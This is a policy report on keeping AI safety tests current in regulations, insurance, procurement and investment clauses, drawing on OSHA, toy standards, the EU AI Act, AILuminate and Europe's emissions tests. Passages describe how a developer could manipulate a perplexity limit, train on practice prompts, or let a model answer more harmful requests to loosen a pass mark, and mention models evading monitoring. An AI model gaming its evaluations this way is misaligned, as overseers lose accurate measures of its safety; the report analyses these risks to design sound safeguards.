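Federal regulations contain more than 9,500 references to standards, according to Bremer, and agencies struggle to keep them up to date. In a 2009 statement that Bremer quotes, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, said the standards it incorporates "quickly become out of date". It said this makes compliance difficult because employers can no longer easily get the old editions. In 2011 OSHA explained that it could not simply adopt the latest editions, for the same reasons of delegation and public comment. When Bremer wrote, OSHA's regulations still referred to crane standards from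 the 1960s, so a company with a modern crane could break the rule and still be safer than one that followed it.

Even deleting a reference can take most of a year. In November 2004 OSHA tried to remove five outdated references with a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone sends a significant objection. ISHN's *OSHA withdraws consensus standards rule* reports that the agency treated one comment as such an objection and withdrew the rule. OSHA (2005) took up the deletions again in a September 2005 notice, nearly ten months after the first attempt. The references were in rules on, for example, sawmills, welding and temporary labour camps, and an OSHA official quoted in ISHN's *OSHA publishes final rule on consensus standards* spoke of standards more than 30 years old.

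Bremer doubted that agencies with extra procedural duties, such as OSHA, could always use direct final rules. But OSHA (2013) used one again to add new editions of the standards for workplace safety signs. It also kept the editions from 1967 and 1968, so employers could follow either set. Keeping the old editions is probably harmless for signs, since an old "Danger" sign still warns people. Keeping an old AI test alongside the new one would repeat the mistake made with Class 0, when manufacturers could choose the old fire test because their product would fail the new one.

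### Stating an outcome and listing tests in guidance

A regulator can require an outcome in the regulation, such as "the agent must not help users commit fraud", and list the tests for that outcome in separate guidance. It could then replace a test by updating the guidance, without formally amending the regulation.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. In Recommendation 2011-5, it tells agencies that want to make a standard mandatory to put it in a binding regulation, rather than use guidance to solve their updating problem. Bremer, whose research for ACUS was the basis of the recommendation, argues that an agency may be unable to penalise a company that ignores guidance. She adds that companies that do follow it may feel they have no choice, even though the public never had a proper chance to comment.

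England's experience with Class 0 supports the second reason, because builders came to treat the guide that recommended Class 0 as if it were law. The guide was easy to amend, but nobody had a duty to do so.

The advice applies less strongly if the outcome itself is the requirement and the regulator will enforce it against a company that passed every listed test. The guidance should then say that passing a test is evidence and not a defence. Companies would be less certain in advance whether they had complied, and some would reasonably complain about that.

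### Accepting an equivalent test

An agency that cannot update its regulation quickly can accept other ways of meeting it. The US Coast Guard approves safety equipment before manufacturers sell it. It can approve a design that follows a newer standard than the one in the regulations if the manufacturer shows that the design is at least as effective. Bremer thinks this works well because the manufacturer has to supply the proof.

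OSHA, which inspects workplaces instead of approving products, can treat following a newer standard than the one in its rule as a trivial ("de minimis") violation. The violation still goes on the employer's record, even if nobody sells equipment that meets the old standard any more. Agencies can also decide not to enforce the old rule, but then companies have to guess what they will do. ACUS recommends that agencies publish the principles they use to decide.

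For the invented regulation, equivalence would let a developer submit its score on version 2.0 as soon as the regulator accepted that version, but would not require it to. A developer with 98% on version 1.0 and 81% on version 2.0 would submit the old score. Equivalence helps careful companies that want to use a better test, but ending the use of the old one requires another measure.

### Expiry dates and review triggers

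A reference with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. People who prefer the old test benefit from delay under a static reference, but an expiry date gives them a reason to help choose a new test. In 2002, the department responsible for Class 0, one of the national fire classes, expected to keep those classes for about three years. It set no end date, and did not remove Class 0 completely from its guide until March 2025.

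Nobody knows in January how long a test will stay valid. If the invented test saturated after eight months, a two-year limit would keep a useless test in use for another 16 months. A six-month limit might retire a good test and make everyone pay for a new one. The clause also has to cover the case where the date arrives and there is no replacement. Many LIBOR contracts lacked this kind of fallback term for a permanent end to the rate.

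A review trigger instead requires a review when, for example, the test's saturation index becomes high or the agent gains a new power. This ties the review to the test's actual condition, but it works only if someone measures that condition and has to act on the result.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law currently defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The department has to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it trains a model, and that outsiders can verify.

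The review has two limits as a template for safety tests. It covers which companies and models fall under the law, not how the companies test their models. And the department can only recommend changes, so if legislators ignore its report, the old definitions stay in force. A review would be stronger if its findings took effect by default. For example, a regulation could say that version 1.0 of a test stops counting 90 days after a review finds it saturated, unless the regulator publishes reasons to keep it.

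### Adopting a revision unless the regulator objects

US toy safety law reverses the usual default. In 2008 Congress made a private toy standard, ASTM F963, legally binding. ASTM International, which writes the standard, must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of any planned revision. The revision becomes law 180 days after the notice unless the Commission tells ASTM within the first 90 days that the change does not improve safety, in which case the existing standard stays in force.

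Under this procedure, the 2023 edition became mandatory in April 2024, about six months after ASTM gave notice. The procedure also allowed the Commission to keep the older section on toy chests in force when the 2008 edition dropped it.

Without agency action, OSHA's rules go out of date, while the Commission's toy rules stay current. Congress could make the toy rules update by default because it wrote the procedure into a statute, which an agency cannot do for itself, and because the Commission can still reject a bad revision.

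Congress gave the Commission less automatic procedures for some other products. For all-terrain vehicles, the Commission has 120 days after a notice to propose an update and 180 more to finish it. For swimming pool drain covers, it has to find that a revision is in the public interest and then give 30 days' notice.

The toy procedure also makes work for the regulator. Bremer notes that the standards body does not have to explain what it changed, so the Commission's staff must identify the changes themselves. Other agencies told her they could not do this for every revision of every standard. She and ACUS would prefer an interested party to file a petition that identifies the changes and explains why they help. The agency could then approve the update through a shortened procedure. This would save the agency effort, but the old edition would stay if nobody filed a petition.

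A 180-day wait is long for AI tests. At the pace of the past two years, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index would change three or four times in that period. A shorter wait would leave the regulator less time to check the new version of a test, and there might be no incident records yet to show whether it predicts harm better than the old one. Automatic adoption also depends on the test's author being trustworthy. ASTM writes its standards in committees that have to balance different interests and hear appeals, but a small university group or a company that sells certificates may have no such procedure.

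### How references change in EU law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend this threshold, and to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which it can adopt without sending the AI Act back through the legislature. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This is much faster than passing the Act itself, which took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Unlike in the toy procedure, a public body writes the change, and elected politicians can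 block it.

A new benchmark adopted under Article 51(3) could bring more models within the strictest rules. But the article does not set a pass mark for safety, and the benchmark would not specify which evaluations those models' developers should run.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The presumption starts only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The reference names a dated edition, so a revised edition does not give the presumption until the Commission has assessed it and published a new reference.

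When the Commission replaces an edition, it usually sets a date on which the old reference will lapse. Until then a company can rely on either edition. A member state or the Parliament can formally object to a standard it thinks is inadequate, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. A company may keep using the standard after that, but has to show in some other way that it complies.

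This combines the certainty of a static reference with a definite end for the old edition, which neither Class 0 nor OSHA's signs had. But the reference can change only as quickly as the standards bodies and the Commission act. If a harmonised standard for AI cited version 1.0 of a test and the test saturated eight months later, the quickest remedy would be to withdraw that part of the reference, since writing a new standard could take years.

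### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows what can happen when a rule depends on one metric. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all N tokens:

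loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

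Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in detail:

- Loss does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.
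- A developer can make the number look worse at almost no cost, without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce a model that acts against people's intentions.

OpenAI's models show the first drawback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

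*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a developer could manipulate a model's perplexity. A model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity, so it would satisfy any limit, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that, but the developer could do something less obvious. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer divides the probability of those tokens by 10¹⁰⁰. The loss rises by 0.23, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 12.6. The other 99.9% of the model's predictions are as good as before.

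Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, because it is at least a concrete number. Competent auditors could read the training code and data, and the developers could improve the measure as people found ways around it. The harder cases are changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

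Kaplan's objections are strong against a rule that uses perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He acknowledged in his post that the measure misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. They disagree more about how much should depend on loss than about whether to measure it.

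Pachocki's proposal also uses an outcome. Developers have to stop based on the metric, but whether they may continue depends on their ability to monitor AI. Safety contracts can also combine a metric with an outcome. A clause such as "The agent must not help users commit fraud" is hard to get around by changing a score, but the parties may argue for months about whether the agent has complied. "At least 95% on version 1.0" is easy to check but easier to manipulate. An insurer can make the outcome the customer's duty, use the score as evidence, and have a change in the scores trigger a review.

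### Clauses for the four documents

The invented policy, tender, regulation and investment agreement can all use the same definition of when to review the test. The clauses here are short illustrations that a lawyer would have to adapt to local law.

> A Review Event occurs when (a) the best agent on the University's leaderboard scores at least 95% and the saturation index is at least 0.7; (b) the Agent gains the power to take an action that the Test does not cover; or (c) the University withdraws the Test. The index uses the best and fifth-best scores, one agent per developer, and an exponent of 0.5.

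Suppose the best agent scored 96% in January and the fifth-best scored 80%. The index would be 0.02, so the parties could sign without an immediate review. If the scores rose to 98% and 96% by September, the index would rise to 0.80. With an exponent of 1, part (a) would have no effect.

Part (b) covers a change that the scores would not reveal, such as an agent that learns to issue refunds.

The insurance policy would say:

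> The Insured receives the discount if the Agent scores at least 95% on version 1.0. After a Review Event, the Insurer may name another test of the same risks, and must name the same test for all its customers. The Insured must take it within 60 days. The result affects the premium only from the next renewal.

The insurer gets new information before it has to set a new price, and the customer does not lose a discount mid-year because the test changed. Naming one test for all customers prevents the insurer from picking an especially hard one for a customer it wants to lose.

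The hospital needs more detail, because its agreement lasts four years. EU procurement law generally allows a public body to change such an agreement during its term if the original documents clearly set out what can change and how.

> Suppliers must score at least 95% on version 1.0. After a Review Event, the Hospital will choose a replacement test and pass mark within 120 days, using the criteria in Schedule 2. Suppliers then have six months to pass. A supplier that does not pass may complete existing orders but may not receive new ones.

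Schedule 2 might require the replacement test to cover the same harms and to come from an author with no financial link to any supplier. The hospital should write the schedule before it knows who the suppliers are, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing a test to suit one of them.

For the regulation, the outcome is the binding part:

> (1) A provider must take effective measures to prevent its agent from helping users commit fraud.
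>
> (2) A score of at least 95% on version 1.0, dated January 2026, is evidence of compliance until 15 January 2028 or until the Authority publishes a finding that a Review Event has occurred, whichever is earlier.
>
> (3) The Authority may accept another test if the provider shows that it detects the same failures at least as well.
>
> (4) Within 60 days of receiving evidence of a Review Event, the Authority must publish the evidence and its decision.

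This wording names a dated edition, as US federal rules must, and gives the university group no power to change the law. Paragraph 4 responds to the Class 0 case, in which officials received a disastrous test result in 2001 and neither published it nor acted on it. A US agency might be able to end the use of version 1.0 by publishing a finding, without a new rulemaking, depending on the statute and on how precisely the regulation defined the finding.

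The investment agreement originally needed everyone's consent for a change, which gave the developer a veto over any test that would make it look worse. An independent assessor, whom the parties choose before they sign, removes the veto:

> Before each release, the Company will give the Investors the Agent's results on the Agreed Test, which is version 1.0 with a pass mark of 95%. After a Review Event, any party may ask the Assessor to name a replacement test and its pass mark, and the Assessor's decision binds all parties. Until then, the Company may release an agent only if it passes version 1.0 and the Assessor has reviewed its safeguards.

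### If the test saturates after eight months

Suppose all four documents took effect on 15 January 2026 and the leaderboard reaches the trigger on 15 September. Version 2.0 is then still three months away.

| Document | With the original clause | With the new clause |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | The discount continues, and the insurer may renew it in January on the same score | The insurer can name a test at once and have results by 14 November, two months before renewal |
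| Hospital tender | Nearly every bidder passes until 2030 | The hospital has until 13 January 2027 to choose a test, and suppliers then have until July |
| Regulation | A pass remains proof of adequate safeguards until an amendment, around 2029 | Once the authority has the evidence, it has 60 days to publish a decision, and the duty to prevent fraud continues either way |
| Investment agreement | Every release passes, and the developer can block a change | An investor can go to the assessor immediately, and new releases need a review of their safeguards |

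Since version 2.0 won't be out in September, the insurer might test the agent on 200 new requests, some of them hidden in documents that the agent has to read. That would be a rougher test than version 2.0, but the insurer needs only enough evidence to decide whether the discount still makes sense. The hospital has a longer deadline, so it can wait for version 2.0 and see how several agents score before setting a pass mark. If they all score around 80%, a pass mark of 95% would leave it without suppliers.

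The regulation leaves the most difficult gap. If the authority publishes its finding in November, a developer can no longer rely on version 1.0 and may have no other accepted test until the authority approves one under paragraph 3. The developer still has to prevent fraud, and would have to show that it does with records of its safeguards, its own tests or an outside review. Small companies would find this harder than large ones. The authority could reduce the burden by delaying the effect of its finding for a few months, but it would then accept a weak test for longer.

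The new clauses cost money even if the test never saturates. Suppliers may charge more because they cannot be sure what they will have to pass in 2028, and the investors have to pay an assessor to be available. For a one-year policy on a low-risk agent, it may be cheaper to name version 1.0 and choose a test again at renewal. A review clause is most justified in the tender and the regulation, because they would otherwise keep the old test for years.

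## Updating a test without losing comparability

Replacing prompts that no longer distinguish between systems can keep a test informative. But the new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a 3% rate of unsafe answers may not mean the same thing on both versions. An insurer wants a current test but also wants to compare this year's customers with last year's.

The first step is versioning, which means releasing dated, numbered editions of a test with a record of what changed. For example, according to its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis uses version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of ability, and has moved version 2.1 to a list of "Legacy Evaluations".

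When two scores have different version numbers, users can tell that they shouldn't compare them directly. To make them comparable, someone has to convert scores on one version into equivalent scores on the other, which statisticians call equating.

### How AILuminate tests and grades chatbots

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy.

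Version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 prompts per category in each half (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts confidential and runs the official test itself. It also doesn't reveal which AI models mark the answers, because a developer that had them could use them to block every answer that would lose marks.

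MLCommons drew the practice and official halves of its test at random from the same pool of prompts, so they should be about equally hard. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 4% of the official ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice set.

The official prompts are not perfectly secret, because MLCommons has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. MLCommons has agreements with developers that authorise this, since thousands of harmful requests would otherwise set off their abuse alarms. A developer could in principle use the agreement to identify the test prompts.

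Most of AILuminate's grades are relative to a reference score. MLCommons takes the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (small by current standards) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference.

| Grade | Unsafe answers compared with the reference | If the reference is 2% | If the reference is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
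| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 6% or more | 3% or more |

If small models improve and the reference falls from 2% unsafe answers to 1%, a chatbot that still gives 2% drops from Good to Fair. A relative grade suits a buyer who wants a product as safe as the competition, but it is less suitable for an insurer, because the chatbot's risk hasn't changed. An insurer should therefore record the percentage as well as the grade.

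Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around its safeguards. MLCommons' separate test of such attacks is still a draft.

### MLCommons' plan to replace prompts

MLCommons expects AILuminate to become less informative over time, and in 2026 it described a "Continuous Prompt Stewardship System" to prevent this. MLCommons would use measurements of each prompt to decide when to replace it. For example, it might retire a prompt because every chatbot now answers it safely, or because it gives nearly the same results as another prompt. After each change, software would check that the test still covered all 12 categories and a range of difficulty, and MLCommons would order new prompts to fill any gaps.

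| Part of AILuminate | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential official test, run by MLCommons | Operating |
| Reserve prompts that can replace official ones | Written for version 1.0 |
| Rule that companies must label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete | Part of the version 1.0 policy |
| Replacing prompts when measurements show a decline | Planned, with first components under construction |
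| Checking coverage and difficulty after each change | Planned |
| Accepting prompts from volunteers and the public as well as contractors | Planned |
| Tracking how much of the test qualified people have reviewed | Planned |

MLCommons has promised a technical paper with the criteria for selecting prompts. Until it publishes them, a buyer cannot tell how far a prompt's performance has to fall before MLCommons replaces the prompt, or how MLCommons will keep scores comparable afterwards.

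MLCommons has an unusually strict rule on obsolete results. A company that advertises a score from a withdrawn version must say that it is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making", and MLCommons can permanently ban a system for breaking its rules. But the rule applies only to companies that publish scores, so it would not change an insurance policy that names version 1.0.

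### What BenchRisk's longevity score means

MLCommons supports its case with BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 measures that would reduce those risks. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including longevity, which is how well the benchmark is protected against losing reliability over time.

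Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers chose by judgement. A protective measure reduces one or both. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can adjust their models until the score improves. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. Refusing to run the test on demand cuts its likelihood by 70%:

risk before = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80

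risk after = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The difference, 0.56, counts toward the benchmark's score. BenchRisk adds up these reductions and converts the total to a scale on which 100 means the benchmark's developers have dealt with every known risk.

MLCommons reports a median longevity score of 5 out of 100, though the rounded scores in the paper give 5.5. AILuminate scored 75, the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. Most academic benchmarks score low because researchers publish the prompts so that others can repeat the work.

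To check whether reviewers agreed, five of the paper's authors separately scored BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, one dissented on 33, and two dissented on 46, so any two reviewers agreed about 79% of the time. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 56% of the time. For the published scores, two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which may have removed some errors. The check covered only BBQ, so it does not show how reliable AILuminate's score of 75 is.

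BenchRisk is closely connected to MLCommons, which calls it "an independent framework". It grew out of MLCommons' working groups, and the first two benchmarks scored were AILuminate and its draft predecessor. Six of BenchRisk's eleven authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. In the BenchRisk paper, McGregor and colleagues mark the shared authorship in their results and acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they scored first.

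The scores are also based on unequal information. For three benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, the benchmark's own authors entered the answers and BenchRisk's authors confirmed them. For the others, reviewers relied on public documents, which McGregor and colleagues say makes those scores too low. The AILuminate paper includes an early version of the questionnaire, which lists periodically adding new prompts as a measure MLCommons had already adopted. A year later, MLCommons was still building the system to do this routinely.

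AILuminate probably deserves a higher longevity score than benchmarks whose prompts anyone can download. But its score of 75 measures precautions, not how long the test will last. The paper compared longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with human performance on seven benchmarks, but had too few cases to draw a conclusion. Keeping prompts secret may also help less than the scoring assumes, since Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit.

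MLCommons describes all 24,000 AILuminate prompts as "human-authored", but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally used language models to produce data. A model might score better on prompts written by a model from the same family, so MLCommons should publish how many prompts a model wrote or edited.

### Measuring each prompt with item response theory

MLCommons plans to base its decisions on item response theory, a statistical method that the designers of school and university entrance tests use. An ordinary score counts every prompt equally. Item response theory estimates how hard each prompt is and how sharply it separates good systems from bad ones, and uses both to estimate each system's underlying ability. In a common version, the probability that a system passes a prompt is:

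P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, which in a behaviour test means its tendency to act safely. The prompt has difficulty b and discrimination d, which is how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability.

Suppose chatbot A has an ability of 1, chatbot B has an ability of 2, and d is 1 for every prompt. On an easy prompt (difficulty −3), A passes 98.2% of the time and B 99.3%. On a hard prompt (difficulty 1.5), A passes 38% of the time and B 62%. The hard prompt is far more useful for telling which chatbot is safer, so the easy one is a candidate for replacement.

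Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three underlying qualities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models across more than 5,000 prompts. They also built three tests of 25 prompts each, which together gave nearly the same estimates of these qualities as the full set.

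A test's author can mix a few new prompts into the current test without counting them toward the score. Once enough systems have answered them, the author can estimate their difficulty and replace an old prompt with a similar new one. Some prompts should stay in both versions as anchors. If unsafe answers rise from 2% to 9% between versions but stay at 3% on the anchors, the new version is probably harder. If they also rise on the anchors, the systems have probably become less safe. A leaked anchor would distort this comparison by making newer systems look safer than they are.

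The method has weaknesses when the test-takers are AI models. A school test may have 40 questions and 10,000 pupils, while Rivera and colleagues had more than 5,000 prompts and 192 models, some of them closely related. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need new estimates.

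A single scale also works only if both versions measure the same mixture of qualities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for checking benchmarks prompt by prompt, shows that one benchmark can mix safety with general reasoning. If a new version adds long legal documents, a chatbot might do worse because it reads them badly, and no formula could then make the new score fairly comparable with the old one.

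### Converting a pass mark

The simplest form of equating needs only a group of reference systems that have taken both versions. Suppose a certifier runs an old and a new version of a behaviour test on 20 systems and records the percentage of unsafe answers, called the violation rate:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 points | 3.0 points |

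The standard deviation measures how widely the systems' scores are spread around the average. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the average. The old pass mark allowed up to 3% unsafe answers, which is 1.25 standard deviations above the old average:

(3.0 − 2.0) / 0.8 = 1.25

new pass mark = 9.0 + 1.25 × 3.0 = 12.75%

A pass mark of 12.75% on the new version is about as strict as the old mark of 3%, though it looks more lenient. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 89% of the reference systems would pass either version at its own mark, but only about 2% would pass the new version if the certifier kept the mark at 3%.

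The figure is not precise to two decimal places. If the systems' scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, testing 20 systems gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the right pass mark could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5% to 14%. Testing 80 systems would halve the standard error.

The certifier should also use the same scorer on both versions. Conversion keeps only the old level of strictness, so if a hospital now thinks 3% was too lenient, it should choose a new mark and say that it has changed the standard. Otherwise suppliers will not know whether the test or the standard has changed.

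### Why the versions have to overlap before saturation

Suppose the certifier waits until the old version is saturated. The 20 systems now give unsafe answers to 0.2% of its 1,000 prompts, an average of two per system, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. To keep the comparison simple, their results on the new version are the same as before.

| | Early overlap | Late overlap |
|---|---|---|
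| Average on the old version | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Standard deviation on the old version | 0.8 points | 0.15 points |
| Standard deviation that chance alone would produce | 0.44 points | 0.14 points |
| Share of the variance due to chance | 31% | 89% |
| Effect of one more unsafe answer on the converted score | 0.4 points | 2 points |
| New equivalent of the old 3% pass mark | 12.75% | 65% |

With a late overlap, the formula would let a chatbot pass while giving unsafe answers to 65% of the prompts. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula treats small differences between systems on the old version as real when they are mostly luck. Correcting for luck would leave a real spread of only about 0.05 points and put the new pass mark above 170%, which is impossible.

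Adding more prompts would postpone the problem. On a test with 12,000 prompts, like AILuminate's official set, chance would produce a spread of only 0.04 percentage points at an average of 0.2%. But a longer test can't distinguish between systems that all behave the same way on it.

A test's author has to finish the new version and run it alongside the old one while the old one still distinguishes between systems, so work has to start well before the saturation index becomes high. An author who starts too late may still be able to convert scores between the versions by running both on older, less safe models, which still get a range of scores on the old version. This works only if somebody has kept those models and the two versions relate to each other in the same way for old and new models.

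### How Europe's car emissions test drifted from the road

The EU used conversion when it changed its vehicle emissions test, with billions of euros at stake. The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), measured the fuel use and emissions of cars running on rollers in a laboratory. Its city section dates from 1970, and regulators added a faster section in the early 1990s. Each car covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and long stops.

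In *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars. New cars produced about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more by 2017.

The official average for new cars fell about 30% over those years, from roughly 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added, the average on the road was about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10%. Anyone who relied on the official figures would have thought progress was three times as fast as it was.

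The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew because manufacturers had learned to use the test's tolerances, most of which were legal, not because drivers had suddenly become much more wasteful. Manufacturers could start with a fully charged battery, test in a warm laboratory and declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. Some technology also saved more fuel in the test than on the road. For example, the car stood still for about a quarter of the NEDC, which increased the measured savings from systems that switch the engine off at stops.

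### Why the old test lasted

From 2009, EU law limited the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured by the NEDC test. The fine eventually reached €95 per gram over the limit for each car sold. Many countries also taxed cars by their official emissions. A better test would have raised nearly every car's figure, increasing taxes and possibly fines.

The 2009 law required the European Commission to check whether the test reflected real emissions, so legislators knew about the weakness. But they wanted an internationally agreed replacement, and UN negotiators did not finish one until 2014. Manufacturers had also designed engines years ahead to meet limits measured with the NEDC, and they argued that changing the test partway through would in effect change the limits. Their argument was fair, although they benefited from the delay.

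In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions only during tests. The fraud did not concern CO2, but it made any laboratory figure harder to defend.

The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with faster driving and fewer stops. Its rules for preparing the car are tighter. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later.

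### Converting the emissions limits

The EU changed the test before it changed the limits. Until the end of 2020 manufacturers still had to meet limits in terms of the old test, NEDC, so each car needed a figure for both NEDC and the new test, WLTP. Running both tests on every car would have been expensive, so the Commission's researchers wrote a program, CO2MPAS, that simulated the NEDC result from WLTP measurements. A manufacturer declared its own NEDC figure, and regulators accepted it if the simulated figure was no more than 4% higher. Otherwise the manufacturer could use the simulated figure or put the car through the NEDC test.

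This gave the EU more than two years of overlapping results. It used them to convert each manufacturer's limit for 2021:

new limit = average WLTP emissions in 2020 × (old limit / average NEDC emissions in 2020)

Suppose a manufacturer's cars averaged 95 grams on the NEDC in 2020, exactly meeting its limit. If the same cars averaged 115 grams on the WLTP, its new limit would be 115 grams. Unlike linear equating, the formula multiplies by a ratio, but it serves the same purpose because a manufacturer that just met the old limit would just meet the new one.

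### How manufacturers could gain from the conversion

A manufacturer could get a looser limit by making its cars look worse on the WLTP in 2020. If, in the same example, it declares 120 grams instead of the 115 it measured, while its NEDC average stays at 95, its limit becomes 120. The next year it declares 115 and is five grams under the limit without improving its cars. For a manufacturer that sells a million cars a year, the fine for exceeding the limit by five grams is €475 million.

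In 2018 the Commission reported evidence that this was happening. Manufacturers' declared WLTP figures were on average 4.5% higher than their measured ones, and in some cases 13% higher. Some had also run tests with a flat battery, or with the system that stops the engine in traffic switched off. Higher figures could raise customers' taxes, which limited how much a manufacturer would want to raise them. But the gain could last for a decade, because the EU defined its limits for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline.

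The EU responded by requiring manufacturers to report measured as well as declared figures, and it used the measured ones to set that starting point at about 110 grams. The 15% cut for 2025 then gave a limit of 93.6 grams.

An AI developer could do the same if its results helped to set a new pass mark. In the equating example, raising the average on the new version from 9% to 10% would raise the pass mark from 12.75% to 13.75%. A developer could raise the average just by letting its model answer a few more harmful requests during the overlap. The certifier can prevent this by choosing the reference systems itself and testing them without the developers' help. Open models, which AILuminate uses in its reference, are useful for this because a developer can't alter a copy the certifier has already downloaded.

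The ICCT found in German data that the gap under the WLTP grew from about 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for cars from 2022. Data from the fuel meters that the EU now requires in new cars show a gap of about 20% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because their owners charged them less often than assumed in the test. With the meters, regulators can see a gap growing without waiting for outside researchers to collect fuel records, as they had to in the NEDC years. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regular sample of conversations from systems in use.

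### Euro NCAP's scheduled revisions

Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997, instead revises its tests on a published schedule, currently every three years, and tells manufacturers about future requirements well in advance. Its members include governments, motoring clubs and insurers, and it gives new cars up to five stars. The 2026 revision reorganised the rating around four stages of an accident, from safe driving to rescue after a crash.

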